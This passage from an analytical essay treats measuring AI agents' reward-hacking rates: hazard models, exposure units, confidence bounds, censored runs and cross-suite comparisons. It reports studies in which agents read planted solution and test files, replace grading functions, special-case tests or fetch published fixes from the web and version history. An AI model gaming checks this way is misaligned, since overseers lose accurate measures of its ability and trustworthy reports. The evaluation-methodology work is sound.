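The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord called the evidence only suggestive and asked for a formal statistical comparison.

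In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. An extra parameter always improves the fit, so a better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6. On this view, an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in an earlier one.

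But a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve even if each task's hazard is constant. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 1 per hour and half have 0.1. At the start, the average hazard is 0.55. After three hours, the agent has failed most of the harder tasks, and the average hazard among the remaining tasks has dropped to 0.16. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

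*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves the footnote's point. Any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard. METR's curve could too, if it falls gently enough. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, close to the value that had changed Ord's mind.

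Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two four-hour runs of one task carry the same total risk as a single run of an equally hard eight-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. If both short runs succeed more often than the long run does, the hazard must rise during a run, since the short runs never reach the later, riskier hours. If they both succeed less often, the hazard falls during a run.

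Zhao applied this comparison to METR's public data, and it showed a falling hazard for none of the models. In the older of two data releases, it suggested a rising hazard for the five most capable models. Results from the newer release were less stable. Three of five leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao used pairs of runs started at different times, but none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The comparison also assumes that longer tasks are no harder per hour than shorter ones. If difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time, the hazard would appear to rise even if nothing changes during a run.

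This evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes Ord's original hypothesis, and none of it concerns cheating. Ord's reasoning partly applies to cheating, because a longer task has more steps and each step may offer a chance to cheat. But an agent that has been stuck for hours may be more likely to cheat than one that has just begun, regardless of how its chance of failure changes. A constant hazard is a convenient starting assumption for cheating, but nobody has established that it holds.

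An evaluator with several runs of each task could still use Zhao's comparison by checking whether two four-hour runs both stay free of cheating as often as one eight-hour run does.

### Pooling runs of different lengths

The formula for λ requires runs of equal length, which few test suites have. Suppose the true hazard is 0.05 per hour, half of an agent's runs last six minutes, and half last eight hours. The agent cheats in 0.5% of the short runs and 33% of the long ones, so the pooled rate is 16.7%. An analyst who has only this pooled rate might put an average length into the formula. The mean length of 4.05 hours gives a hazard of 0.045 per hour, which is 10% too low. The geometric mean, a natural choice for lengths that range from minutes to hours, is 0.89 hours and gives 0.205 per hour, four times the true hazard.

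The geometric mean fails because it gives far too much weight to short runs, which contain almost none of the work. The ordinary mean counts the work correctly but ignores that a run can have only one first hack. It therefore always underestimates the hazard, and the error grows as the hazard rises. If the true hazard were 0.5 per hour, the agent would cheat in 51.5% of all runs, and the mean length would give an estimate of 0.18 per hour, just over a third of the true value.

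The better method is maximum likelihood, which finds the hazard that makes the observed results most probable. A run of length T stays clean with probability e^(−λT) and contains a hack with probability 1 − e^(−λT). Multiplying these probabilities over all runs gives the likelihood of the whole data set. The likelihood is highest where

Σ (cheating runs) Tᵢ/(e^(λTᵢ) − 1) = Σ (clean runs) Tᵢ

where Tᵢ is the length of run i. The right side is the total length of the clean runs. The left side falls steadily as λ rises, so as long as there is at least one run of each kind, exactly one value of λ solves the equation, and a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. If all runs have the same length, the solution is the earlier formula.

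For 200 six-minute runs with one hack and 200 eight-hour runs with 66, the equation gives λ = 0.050 per hour, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.038 to 0.062. The short runs make up half the sample but supply only 1.5% of the statistical information about λ. Adding more short tasks to a suite would substantially lower its published percentage but barely improve the estimate of λ.

Evaluators can get a still better estimate if they record when each hack happened. They count exposure only up to the first hack, or to the end of the run if there is none, and divide the number of first hacks by the total exposure. They can also calculate this separately for different parts of a run. Suppose ten of 100 runs contain a hack, each run has 100 steps, and eight of the ten hacks occur in the last ten steps. The hazard is then about 0.0002 per step in the first 90 steps and 0.0085 in the last ten,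 a 38-fold difference that the overall average of 0.001 doesn't show.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this approach to a different event, the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode. Agents that never make the claim leave the data at step 20 as "censored", meaning that they count as event-free up to that point and nothing is assumed about later steps. The study then fits the hazard at each step:

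logit(hᵢ(t)) = αₜ + Xᵢᵀβ

The logit of a probability h is ln(h/(1 − h)). The term αₜ gives every step its own baseline, and Xᵢᵀβ adjusts for the model and the experimental condition. An evaluator could use the same regression with reward hacks as the event, without assuming a constant hazard. If αₜ were equal at every step, the hazard would be constant.

Such an analysis needs a rule for when a hack begins. *BenchShield* records the agent's reconnaissance, first attempt and first success separately. It also gives each one's position as a fraction of the run, which makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. But a hack halfway through a run could be at step 10 or step 1,000, so calculating a rate per step requires the original step numbers.

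### Few hacks or none

An agent that never cheats in a test may still have a hazard above zero. If its hazard is λ per hour, the chance that it completes 300 one-hour runs without a hack is e^(−300λ). This chance is 5% when λ = ln(20)/300, or about 0.01 per hour, which is the 95% upper bound on the hazard. The 300 clean runs are therefore compatible with a 33% chance of cheating at least once in a 40-hour working week. More generally, the upper bound after a test with no hacks is about 3 divided by the total exposure.

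Many published counts are smaller. In Gray Swan's tests, Beam never sent credentials to a fake host in five episodes, which leaves an upper bound of 45% per episode. When the system had a weak administrator password, Beam harmed a third party in three of five episodes, with a 95% interval from 15% to 95%. The largest count in the *Beam Model Technical Report* is 6 of 44 episodes, or 14%, with an interval from 5% to 27%. In those six episodes, Beam copied an insecure fix from an internal forum, and the fix passed the tests.

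When there is exactly one hack in N independent runs, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^N + N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1) = 0.05

The left side is the chance of at most one hack. With N = 125, the bound is 3.7%, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 4.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker would be one hack in 125 runs, but Gray Swan evidently made more runs than that. Three hacks in 375 runs would also give 0.8%, but the bound would drop to about 2%.

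These bounds are valid only if the runs are independent. If an agent never hacked in 125 independent runs, the bound would be 2.4%. But if the five repeats of each scenario always ended the same way, the evaluator would effectively have 25 observations, and the bound would rise to 11%. Scenarios may also resemble each other, since Faisal reports that Gray Swan's 25 scenarios share 11 environments. One remedy is to resample whole scenarios or environments, rather than single runs, when calculating the interval.

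Applying the formula for λ to each end of a per-run rate's confidence interval gives the interval for the hourly rate. For Claude Opus 5.5, the per-run interval is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the upper end of the hourly interval is 6.7 times the lower end, whatever the length of the runs.

Small counts make it especially hard to rank models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of five models that had each attempted 498 software repairs once. In a review published in late 2025, it reported that o4-mini had passed five tasks with code that satisfied the tests but didn't properly fix the problem. It found no such cases for the other four models, which included GPT-5. The rate for o4-mini is therefore 1.0%, with an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the upper bound for GPT-5 is 0.6%. If those two models had the same rate, all five hacks would come from o4-mini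 one time in 32, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence that the five models differ is much stronger, because if all five had the same rate, all five hacks would come from a single model only one time in 625.

If the hazard is constant and no run contains a hack, the upper bound on the hazard depends only on total exposure, so 30 clean ten-hour runs give the same bound as 300 clean one-hour runs. If agents instead tend to start cheating after several hours, the ten-hour runs could reveal it, but no number of one-hour runs would.

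## What to divide by: human hours, running time, steps or chances to cheat

The hazard formulas work with any unit of exposure, but the choice of unit can change which of two agents seems to cheat more readily, as with agents A and B.

### One task in six units

Suppose a task takes a skilled person eight hours, and its reference solution, which the task's author wrote to show that the task can be done, is 500 lines long. Agent C attempts the task 100 times and reward-hacks in ten runs. In each run, it works for 40 minutes, takes 120 steps, processes 3.6 million tokens and runs the tests six times. Agent D also attempts the task 100 times and reward-hacks in 20 runs. In each run, it works for 100 minutes, takes 400 steps, processes 40 million tokens and runs the tests ten times.

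| Unit of exposure | C, per run | D, per run | C's hazard | D's hazard | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours | 8 | 8 | 0.013 per hour | 0.028 per hour | D |
| Lines in the reference solution | 500 | 500 | 0.21 per 1,000 lines | 0.45 per 1,000 lines | D |
| Running time | 40 minutes | 100 minutes | 0.16 per hour | 0.13 per hour | C |
| Steps | 120 | 400 | 0.088% per step | 0.056% per step | C |
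| Tokens | 3.6 million | 40 million | 0.029 per million | 0.0056 per million | C |
| Test runs | 6 | 10 | 1.7% per test run | 2.2% per test run | D |

Which ranking matters depends on the decision. Someone with a single task that would take a person eight hours should prefer C, because it cheats in 10% of its runs and D cheats in 20%. But if an agent works through a queue of such tasks for eight hours overnight, C is more likely than D to have cheated by morning (72% against 66%), because it would have finished 12 tasks and D fewer than five.

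### Human hours and lines of code

Human task length depends on the task and not on the agent, so the evaluator can know it before the run. If two agents attempt identical tasks, dividing by human hours can't change their ranking. The unit is useful when the tasks differ in length, or when someone wants to predict the risk on a new task and knows only how long it would take a person.

Human hours are a poor guide to how much an agent does. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks in several occupations. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions. At those averages, an agent would finish a task that takes a person eight hours in 56 minutes, with one action for every 28 the person takes.

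This ratio varies, so human hours can't be converted to running time by multiplying by a single number. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler in Rust. It estimated that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each project, but stopped the agents after two to ten hours, depending on the task. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent took at least one action that looked like an attempted exploit. That is a hazard of 0.0037 per human hour if every project takes an expert 40 hours, and 0.00037 if every project takes 400. Per hour of running time, the hazard is 0.074 if every run lasted two hours and 0.015 if every run lasted ten.

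Tasks that are quick for people can be a lot of work for an agent. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, 44.4% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour were hard for the agents.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of reward hacking on long coding projects, measures length by the number of lines in the reference solution. Lines are easy to count, and using them avoids having to time people on projects that would take weeks. But they measure the finished product rather than the work, so a fault that takes three days to find and one line to repair would count as almost no exposure.

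### Running time

A manager deciding how often to check on an agent needs a rate per hour of running time. This rate depends partly on the computers that serve the model. If a provider doubles the model's speed and the agent behaves as before, each run takes half as long and the rate per hour doubles.

Running time can also include long stretches when the agent does nothing. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a set period and recorded how long the agents took. They reviewed transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could classify 158 of them. In 14 of those, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work.

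The longest period requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Astra ran about 12 times longer when asked to work for the longest period, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. If it cheated no more in the extra time, its hourly rate would be about a twelfth of the rate for the shortest period. A published hourly rate should therefore be accompanied by any time instruction the agent received. Without such an instruction, Astra's median running time over the 222 tasks was 10 minutes, compared with 13 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

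### Steps and tokens

A rate per step suits a monitor that reads an agent's work one step at a time, and steps show where in a run a hack happened. But agents differ even more in steps than in running time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 software tasks. The table gives each model's medians and the hazards that would follow if every model cheated in 10% of its runs and every run had the median length.

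| Model | Median steps | Median running time | Hazard per step | Hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 36 minutes | 0.32% | 0.18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 73 | 69 minutes | 0.14% | 0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 127 | 56 minutes | 0.083% | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 137 | 100 minutes | 0.077% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 160 | 51 minutes | 0.066% | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 160 | 80 minutes | 0.066% | 0.08 |
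| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 166 | 40 minutes | 0.063% | 0.16 |

If seven models had the same reward-hacking rate per run on the same tasks, their hazards would still differ fivefold per step and nearly threefold per hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have the lowest hazard per step and the second highest per hour.

Some of the difference in steps may come from the tools. GPT-6 Astra had a single command-line tool, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had seven tools, with separate ones for reading, writing and searching files. An agent that makes four edits and runs a test in one command takes one step, while an agent that does each of these separately takes five.

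A high step count can mean a difficult task or a persistent agent. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 coding agents on a standard set of software repairs, and all of them took more steps on harder tasks. But on tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful agents took more steps than the unsuccessful ones.

Some steps only repeat earlier ones. Desai and colleagues found a run in which the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Counting each repeat as a chance to cheat that the agent didn't take would make it look more honest.

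Tokens have a further problem, because most harnesses send the model the whole history of the run again at every step. If each step adds 500 tokens to that history, a run of n steps processes

500 · n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. This is where the token counts for C and D come from: 120 steps give 3.6 million and 400 steps give 40 million, so D takes 3.3 times as many steps as C but processes 11 times as many tokens. In SWE-Marathon, text that the models wrote made up only about 0.5% of all tokens.

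Harnesses handle this history differently. Desai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in two of them, and the median run used 0.40 million tokens in the first and 4.8 million in the second. If the per-run rate were the same in both, the hazard per token would be 12 times as high in the first. Counting only the tokens the model writes excludes the repeated history, but a model that reasons at length before each action would still appear to have more exposure.

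### Chances to cheat

An agent can't tamper with a test result before there is one, and has little reason to when the test passes, so the risk of cheating varies over a run. Dividing by hours, steps or tokens ignores this. An evaluator could instead divide by the number of occasions on which cheating was possible and would have helped, such as failed test runs or scored submissions.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) supplies evidence for this approach. Its tasks are chains of up to seven stages, where each stage is a piece of work rather than a single agent step. Exploits were rare in the shortest chains, rose moderately up to four stages, and jumped at five. The fifth stage is the first that the benchmark checks against something the agent can't see, such as hidden data or a memory limit. Dividing by the number of stages would count a five-stage chain as only 25% longer than a four-stage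 one and hide the fact that only the longer chain has such a check.

Whether C or D has the higher hazard depends on what counts as a chance to cheat. D has the higher hazard per test run. But if four of C's six test runs fail and nine of D's ten fail, the hazard per failed test run is higher for C, at 2.6% compared with 2.4% for D.

Evaluators may also overlook chances that the agent finds or creates. In METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, every intermediate submission was a chance to expose hidden tests, even if it never affected the final score. An agent can also search the disk for an answer key without running any tests. And an agent that tests its work often, which is good practice, has more chances and so a lower rate per chance than an equally dishonest agent that rarely tests. Counts of chances are best for finding out what leads an agent to cheat, and are less useful for predicting its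 behaviour on a new project because nobody knows beforehand how many chances will arise.

### Rates per turn and per conversation

Developers who study real use often have only logs, without task lengths. OpenAI published two rates from such logs in March 2026, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Nitishinskaya. Metagaming is their term for reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring that are not part of the scenario in the prompt. An agent that plans to get around a grader has to think about the grader first, but metagaming is not itself cheating.

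In a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample of public ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of assistant turns. Because the first rate is per conversation and the second is per turn, they don't show that ChatGPT metagames three times as often as Codex.

Suppose each Codex conversation has 100 assistant turns, and metagaming appears in just one turn of each affected conversation. Codex's rate per turn is then 0.0001%, and ChatGPT's rate of 0.03% is 300 times as high. To convert ChatGPT's rate to a rate per conversation, suppose each conversation has five turns. If each turn carries an independent risk of 0.03%, about 0.15% of conversations contain metagaming. If metagaming instead fills every turn of the conversations where it occurs, only 0.03% of conversations contain it.

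The two rates wouldn't be comparable even after a correct conversion, because they come from different products and OpenAI warns that rates can't be compared between models. A turn may also mean different things in the two samples, since an assistant's reply in ChatGPT could be a sentence or the result of many tool calls.

OpenAI used another unit, the task, for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in 0.251% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. Someone who gives the agent 20 similar tasks a day can expect this to happen in one task about every 20 days, and the estimate doesn't require knowing how long the tasks take. The figure covers more than reward hacking, since it also counts actions such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. The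 rate per task alone wouldn't be enough to make the same estimate for tasks longer than those in the sample.

### When exposure starts and stops

The clock normally starts when the agent receives its instruction. It should stop when the agent can no longer cheat, but published running times don't all follow this rule. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko stop their timer when the agent's session ends. Vrdoljak and colleagues report how long the task's container (the isolated environment where the agent works) stays open, which includes grading. If grading takes ten minutes after a 30-minute run, using the container time makes the hazard per hour 25% too low.

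Ending exposure at the first hack is straightforward with steps or minutes but awkward with human hours, which are measured for the whole task. If C hacks at step 60 of 120 on a task that takes a person eight hours, an evaluator could record four human hours of exposure, but this assumes that every step covers an equal share of the person's work. C may have spent 50 steps on something that takes a person ten minutes.

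Counting all hacks requires a different calculation from counting first hacks, because an agent's behaviour can change after the first. Suppose a model in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* plays ten games in a row, first hacks in game four and then hacks in every later game. Its first hack came after four games, a rate of 25% per game, but it hacked in seven of the ten games, a rate of 70%. The benchmark instead reports the share of sequences that contain at least one hack. Sequences have one game in some experiments and three in the main ranking, so those percentages aren't directly comparable.

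An evaluator can estimate one hazard for the time before the first hack, λ₀, and another rate for the time after it, λ₁. With both constant, the expected number of hacks in a run of length T is

E = p + λ₁ · (T − p/λ₀)

where p is the chance of at least one hack. The bracket is the average time left after the first hack, counting zero for clean runs. For C, p is 10%, λ₀ is 0.0132 per human hour and the bracket is 0.41 hours. If the first hack changes nothing, 100 runs contain about 10.5 hacks. If C hacks once an hour after its first, they contain about 51, still in only ten runs.

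The count also needs a rule for hacks that are reused. If an agent replaces a grading function and then submits six programs to it, that could count as one hack or six. Counting one is better for estimating how often the agent decides to cheat, and counting six is better for estimating how many scores are false.

### Runs that end early

Many long runs end because they reach a limit on time, steps or tokens. Desai and colleagues assigned a main cause to 526 failures, and 165 of them (31%) were timeouts. If such a run contains no hack, the evaluator should treat it as censored at the cut-off, because counting the whole task as exposure would make the estimated hazard too low.

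This treatment is sound only if runs that reach the limit are no more likely to cheat next than other runs at the same point. That is doubtful when an agent runs out of time because it is stuck. The treatment also fails if agents tend to cheat just before submitting, since a run that times out never reaches that stage.

Some evaluators exclude these runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues reran any attempt that reached the limit of 1,000 steps or the limit on output tokens, and left the original out of the results. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, they excluded 55 runs and scored 495. The scored runs averaged 182 steps, or about 90,000 in total. If all 55 excluded runs reached 1,000 steps, they contained another 55,000, so a tenth of the runs would account for 38% of the steps. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring coding ability, but a cheating rate based on the remaining runs would leave out nearly all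 of the model's longest work.

Runs can also be short because the agent stops on its own. C's hazard of 0.158 per hour of running time gives a per-run rate of 10% over 40 minutes. If C instead gave up after five minutes in half of its runs, the per-run rate would fall to 5.7%, although C would be just as likely to cheat in any given minute of running time. A fast, competent agent also has a lower per-run rate because its runs are short. That low rate is real and matters to someone who gives the agent similar tasks, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent would cheat on a project that keeps it busy for days.

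Running time can differ between successes and failures too. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing microscope images, the median run with a very low score took 21 minutes, and the median run with a good score took ten. Within a single task, slower runs scored no worse, so the gap probably arises because hard tasks take longer and yield lower scores. To convert METR's minimum of 16% of apparent successes into an hourly rate, an analyst would therefore need the running times of those successes, because the average over all runs could be too long.

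### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a simple loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
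| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would never have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. If METR found all the cheating, the model's honest ability lies between the two. When the cheating runs count as successes, the model's pass rate falls so slowly with task length that the fitted curve reaches 50% only far beyond METR's longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three measurements robust.

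Discarding the runs looks like a neutral compromise, but it removes far more evidence from long tasks than from short ones. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.1 per human hour and the evaluator makes six runs of each task:

| Task length | Share of runs discarded | Chance that a task loses all six runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 2.8% |
| 24 hours | 91% | 57% |

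With equal numbers of runs at the three lengths, the evaluator would discard 52% of the runs but 80% of the human hours. Over half of the 24-hour tasks would have no data left, even though the agent is no more likely to cheat in an hour of a long task than in an hour of a short one. METR likewise reports that discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs left several informative long tasks without any data. This is why the upper end of the confidence interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

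The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding the runs in which it cheated removes attempts that would otherwise have failed, so the model looks more capable than it is. This could partly explain why the estimate rises from 11.3 to 71 hours.

Dividing task length by an agent's time horizon would measure length relative to the agent's ability, but the unit of exposure would then depend on how METR treats cheating, which is the behaviour the rate is supposed to measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an eight-hour task would be 71% of the horizon under METR's standard method, 11% if METR discards the cheating runs and less than 3% if it counts them as successes.

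Estimating the hazard doesn't require this choice, because a cheating run counts as neither a pass nor a failure. The 24-hour tasks in the example would then supply the most evidence about the hazard, whereas discarding their cheating runs would leave almost none.

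## Why rates from different test suites disagree

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. Tasks are generally longer on RE-Bench, so o3 would cheat in a much larger share of runs there even if its hourly hazard of cheating were the same on both suites. Task length could therefore, in principle, explain the whole gap.

### How much of the gap length explains

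A per-run rate of 30% over the eight hours of a RE-Bench task is a hazard of 0.045 per human hour. At that hazard, HCAST tasks would need an effective length of about nine minutes to produce cheating in only 0.7% of runs. The effective length is the length that, if all tasks shared it, would give the same overall rate.

Some HCAST tasks do take about nine minutes, but a few long tasks can greatly raise the effective length. METR (2026) counted 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its original time-horizon suite, of which seven are the RE-Bench tasks and the other seven are in HCAST. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's time-horizon graph, another 14 tasks in the suite take one to four hours. These must all belong to HCAST, since the suite's non-HCAST tasks take either eight hours or less than a minute.

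Suppose METR ran o3 equally often on each of the 97 HCAST tasks, and o3 had the same hazard on all of them as on RE-Bench. o3 would cheat in at least 30% of runs on the seven longest tasks and at least 4.4% of runs on the 14 tasks that take one to four hours. Even if it never cheated on the other 76 tasks, its overall rate would be 2.8%, four times the rate METR found. The effective length of an HCAST task is therefore at least 38 minutes rather than nine.

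Task length can account for at most an 11-fold difference between the suites, and something else must account for at least a further fourfold difference. o3's hazard was at most 0.010 per hour on HCAST, compared with 0.045 on RE-Bench. Detection could explain part of the remaining difference, because METR searched for hacks differently on the two suites. But it could explain all of it only if METR's search on HCAST missed at least three quarters of the cheating runs.

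The RE-Bench hazard is an average over very different tasks, and o3 cheated in every run on one of them. If METR excluded the task it considered ambiguous and weighted the other six equally, the task where o3 always cheated accounts for more than half of the 30% rate. The other five would average 16%, or 0.022 per hour, which is still about twice the highest hazard consistent with the HCAST figure.

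### Visible scoring code, difficulty and the harness

METR did not test its three suggested explanations, for example by hiding the scoring function on RE-Bench. Other researchers have varied similar conditions one at a time.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models played the word-guessing game Wordle with the answer stored in a file. The experiment's six levels ranged from the easiest, where the prompt told the model where the file was, to the hardest, where the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. The game stayed the same, but models cheated less as the file became harder to find. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every run at the easiest level and never at any other. This supports METR's suggestion about visible scoring code, since an agent that can already see the code doesn't have to look for a weakness.

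The same benchmark varied the difficulty of the games, and most models cheated more on harder ones. Two of the games became longer when made harder, because the model had to move more disks or undo more shuffles. Wordle became shorter, because the experimenters made it harder by cutting the guesses from six to two. An analyst who divided the cheating rate by the number of guesses allowed would see the hazard rise steeply as the game got shorter. Difficulty and length usually increase together in coding suites, so an analyst comparing short and long coding tasks can easily confuse the effect of length with that of difficulty.

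There is less evidence about the harness. When METR moved its evaluations from the Vivaria harness to Inspect, it ran o3 in both. On the original tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, and its scores were significantly higher in Vivaria. On the newer suite, the horizons were almost identical, at 116 and 119 minutes. These results measure ability, and METR did not publish cheating rates for the two harnesses. But they suggest that changing the harness alone would be unlikely to produce a fourfold difference, unless the new harness also changed what the agent could see or reach.

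### Confounding

When two suites differ in a property other than length that affects cheating, comparing their rates mixes the effect of that property with the effect of length. This is called *confounding*. Three properties of tasks matter most. *Difficulty* is how likely an honest attempt is to fail. *Solvability* is whether any honest solution exists. *Ease of cheating* is how little work it takes to find and use a hack.

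RE-Bench and HCAST differ in task length, difficulty, ease of cheating and harness. Adjusting for length leaves the other differences in place, so an analyst who divides both rates by hours will attribute their effects to the agent or to the passage of time. Experiments that change one condition while keeping the tasks the same show how large such effects can be.

### One sentence in the prompt

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder to each of 89 command-line tasks containing the task's reference solution and tests. Software in the environment logged every time an agent opened those files. The researchers ran five agents on each task under five prompts, which differed in at most one short instruction. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent read or altered the planted files.

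| Instruction added to the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| There may be an information leak; don't exploit it | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solution or test files | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
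| Don't read the folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

Assuming its runs were equally long, GPT-5.6 Sol's hazard falls about sevenfold between the first row and the third. This drop comes from a short warning and is larger than the unexplained difference between HCAST and RE-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the vague warning than without it, but with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, the rise could be chance.

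Some of the drop may reflect clearer rules rather than greater restraint. Without a warning, the agent's only guidance was a file in the folder that described the folder's contents but did not forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. This was logged as a hack. The rates without a warning therefore include agents that may not have realized the folder was off limits, so these rates are hard to compare with those from a suite that states its rules.

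Instructions not to hack affect rates differently across models and tasks. On Anthropic's impossible tasks, such an instruction nearly halved Claude Mythos Preview's hacking rate on coding, while Claude Opus 4.6's rate on graphical interfaces went up. o3 barely responded to such instructions on the RE-Bench task of speeding up a language model fine-tuning script. It planned to cheat in most runs under each of METR's prompts, including 14 of 20 runs in which the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences.

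A small independent replication of that task, which used an AI judge to detect hacks, got a different result with different prompt wording. o3 cheated in all ten runs with the original prompt, and telling it not to copy the reference model made no difference. When the prompt warned that any attempt to cheat would disqualify it, o3 cheated in three of ten runs. A difference that large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. Both results come from one model on one task.

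### Eight settings, eight rates

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares models' rates of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, across eight settings. In one, the agent must summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the agent can get full marks by inventing a summary. In another, the agent can reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. Two settings use programming problems, one set easy and one hard, in which one of the tests expects a wrong answer. The others cover customer service, an email assistant and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

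Most of the models tested are now old, but the differences between settings are still informative. Every frontier model cheated at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Rates were highest on the easy programming problems, one of the multiple-choice settings and the sales task, though the order of the settings varied between models.

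Models cheated more on harder games but less on harder programming problems, probably because of how hacks were counted. A programming run counts as a hack only if the submitted code passes every test, including the incorrect test, so the agent has to solve the real problem as well as special-case that test. On a hard problem, an agent may try to cheat and still fail. Greater difficulty can therefore increase attempted hacks but reduce successful ones, and two suites that count differently could show opposite trends.

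The eight settings don't all use the same kind of score. In the customer service setting, the agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the score is how much more often it withholds the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. The email score is also a difference between two rates. In the other six settings, the score is the share of runs with a hack. An average over all eight is reasonable for ranking models, but it is not a per-run rate, so the hazard formula can't convert it into an hourly rate.

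The ratio between two models' rates also differs from one suite to another. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On average, the training raised the cheating rate by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. For DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning successor R1, the increase over the whole suite was 56%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a 23-fold increase on a benchmark of tool use, from 0.6% for V3 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, a model related to R1. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, but the tasks probably explain much of the discrepancy.

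More reasoning at test time also had a small effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at low and high reasoning effort cheated more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

### Closing off the answers

Cursor ran the same tasks in two harnesses that differed in what the agent could access. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the strict harness, which replaces the project's version history with a single snapshot before the agent starts and blocks the internet except for approved sites that supply software packages. Agents in the standard harness had used both the version history and the internet to find fixes. An auditor model found that Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, looked up the published fix on the web in 57% of its SWE-bench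 Pro runs and retrieved it from the version history in 9%.

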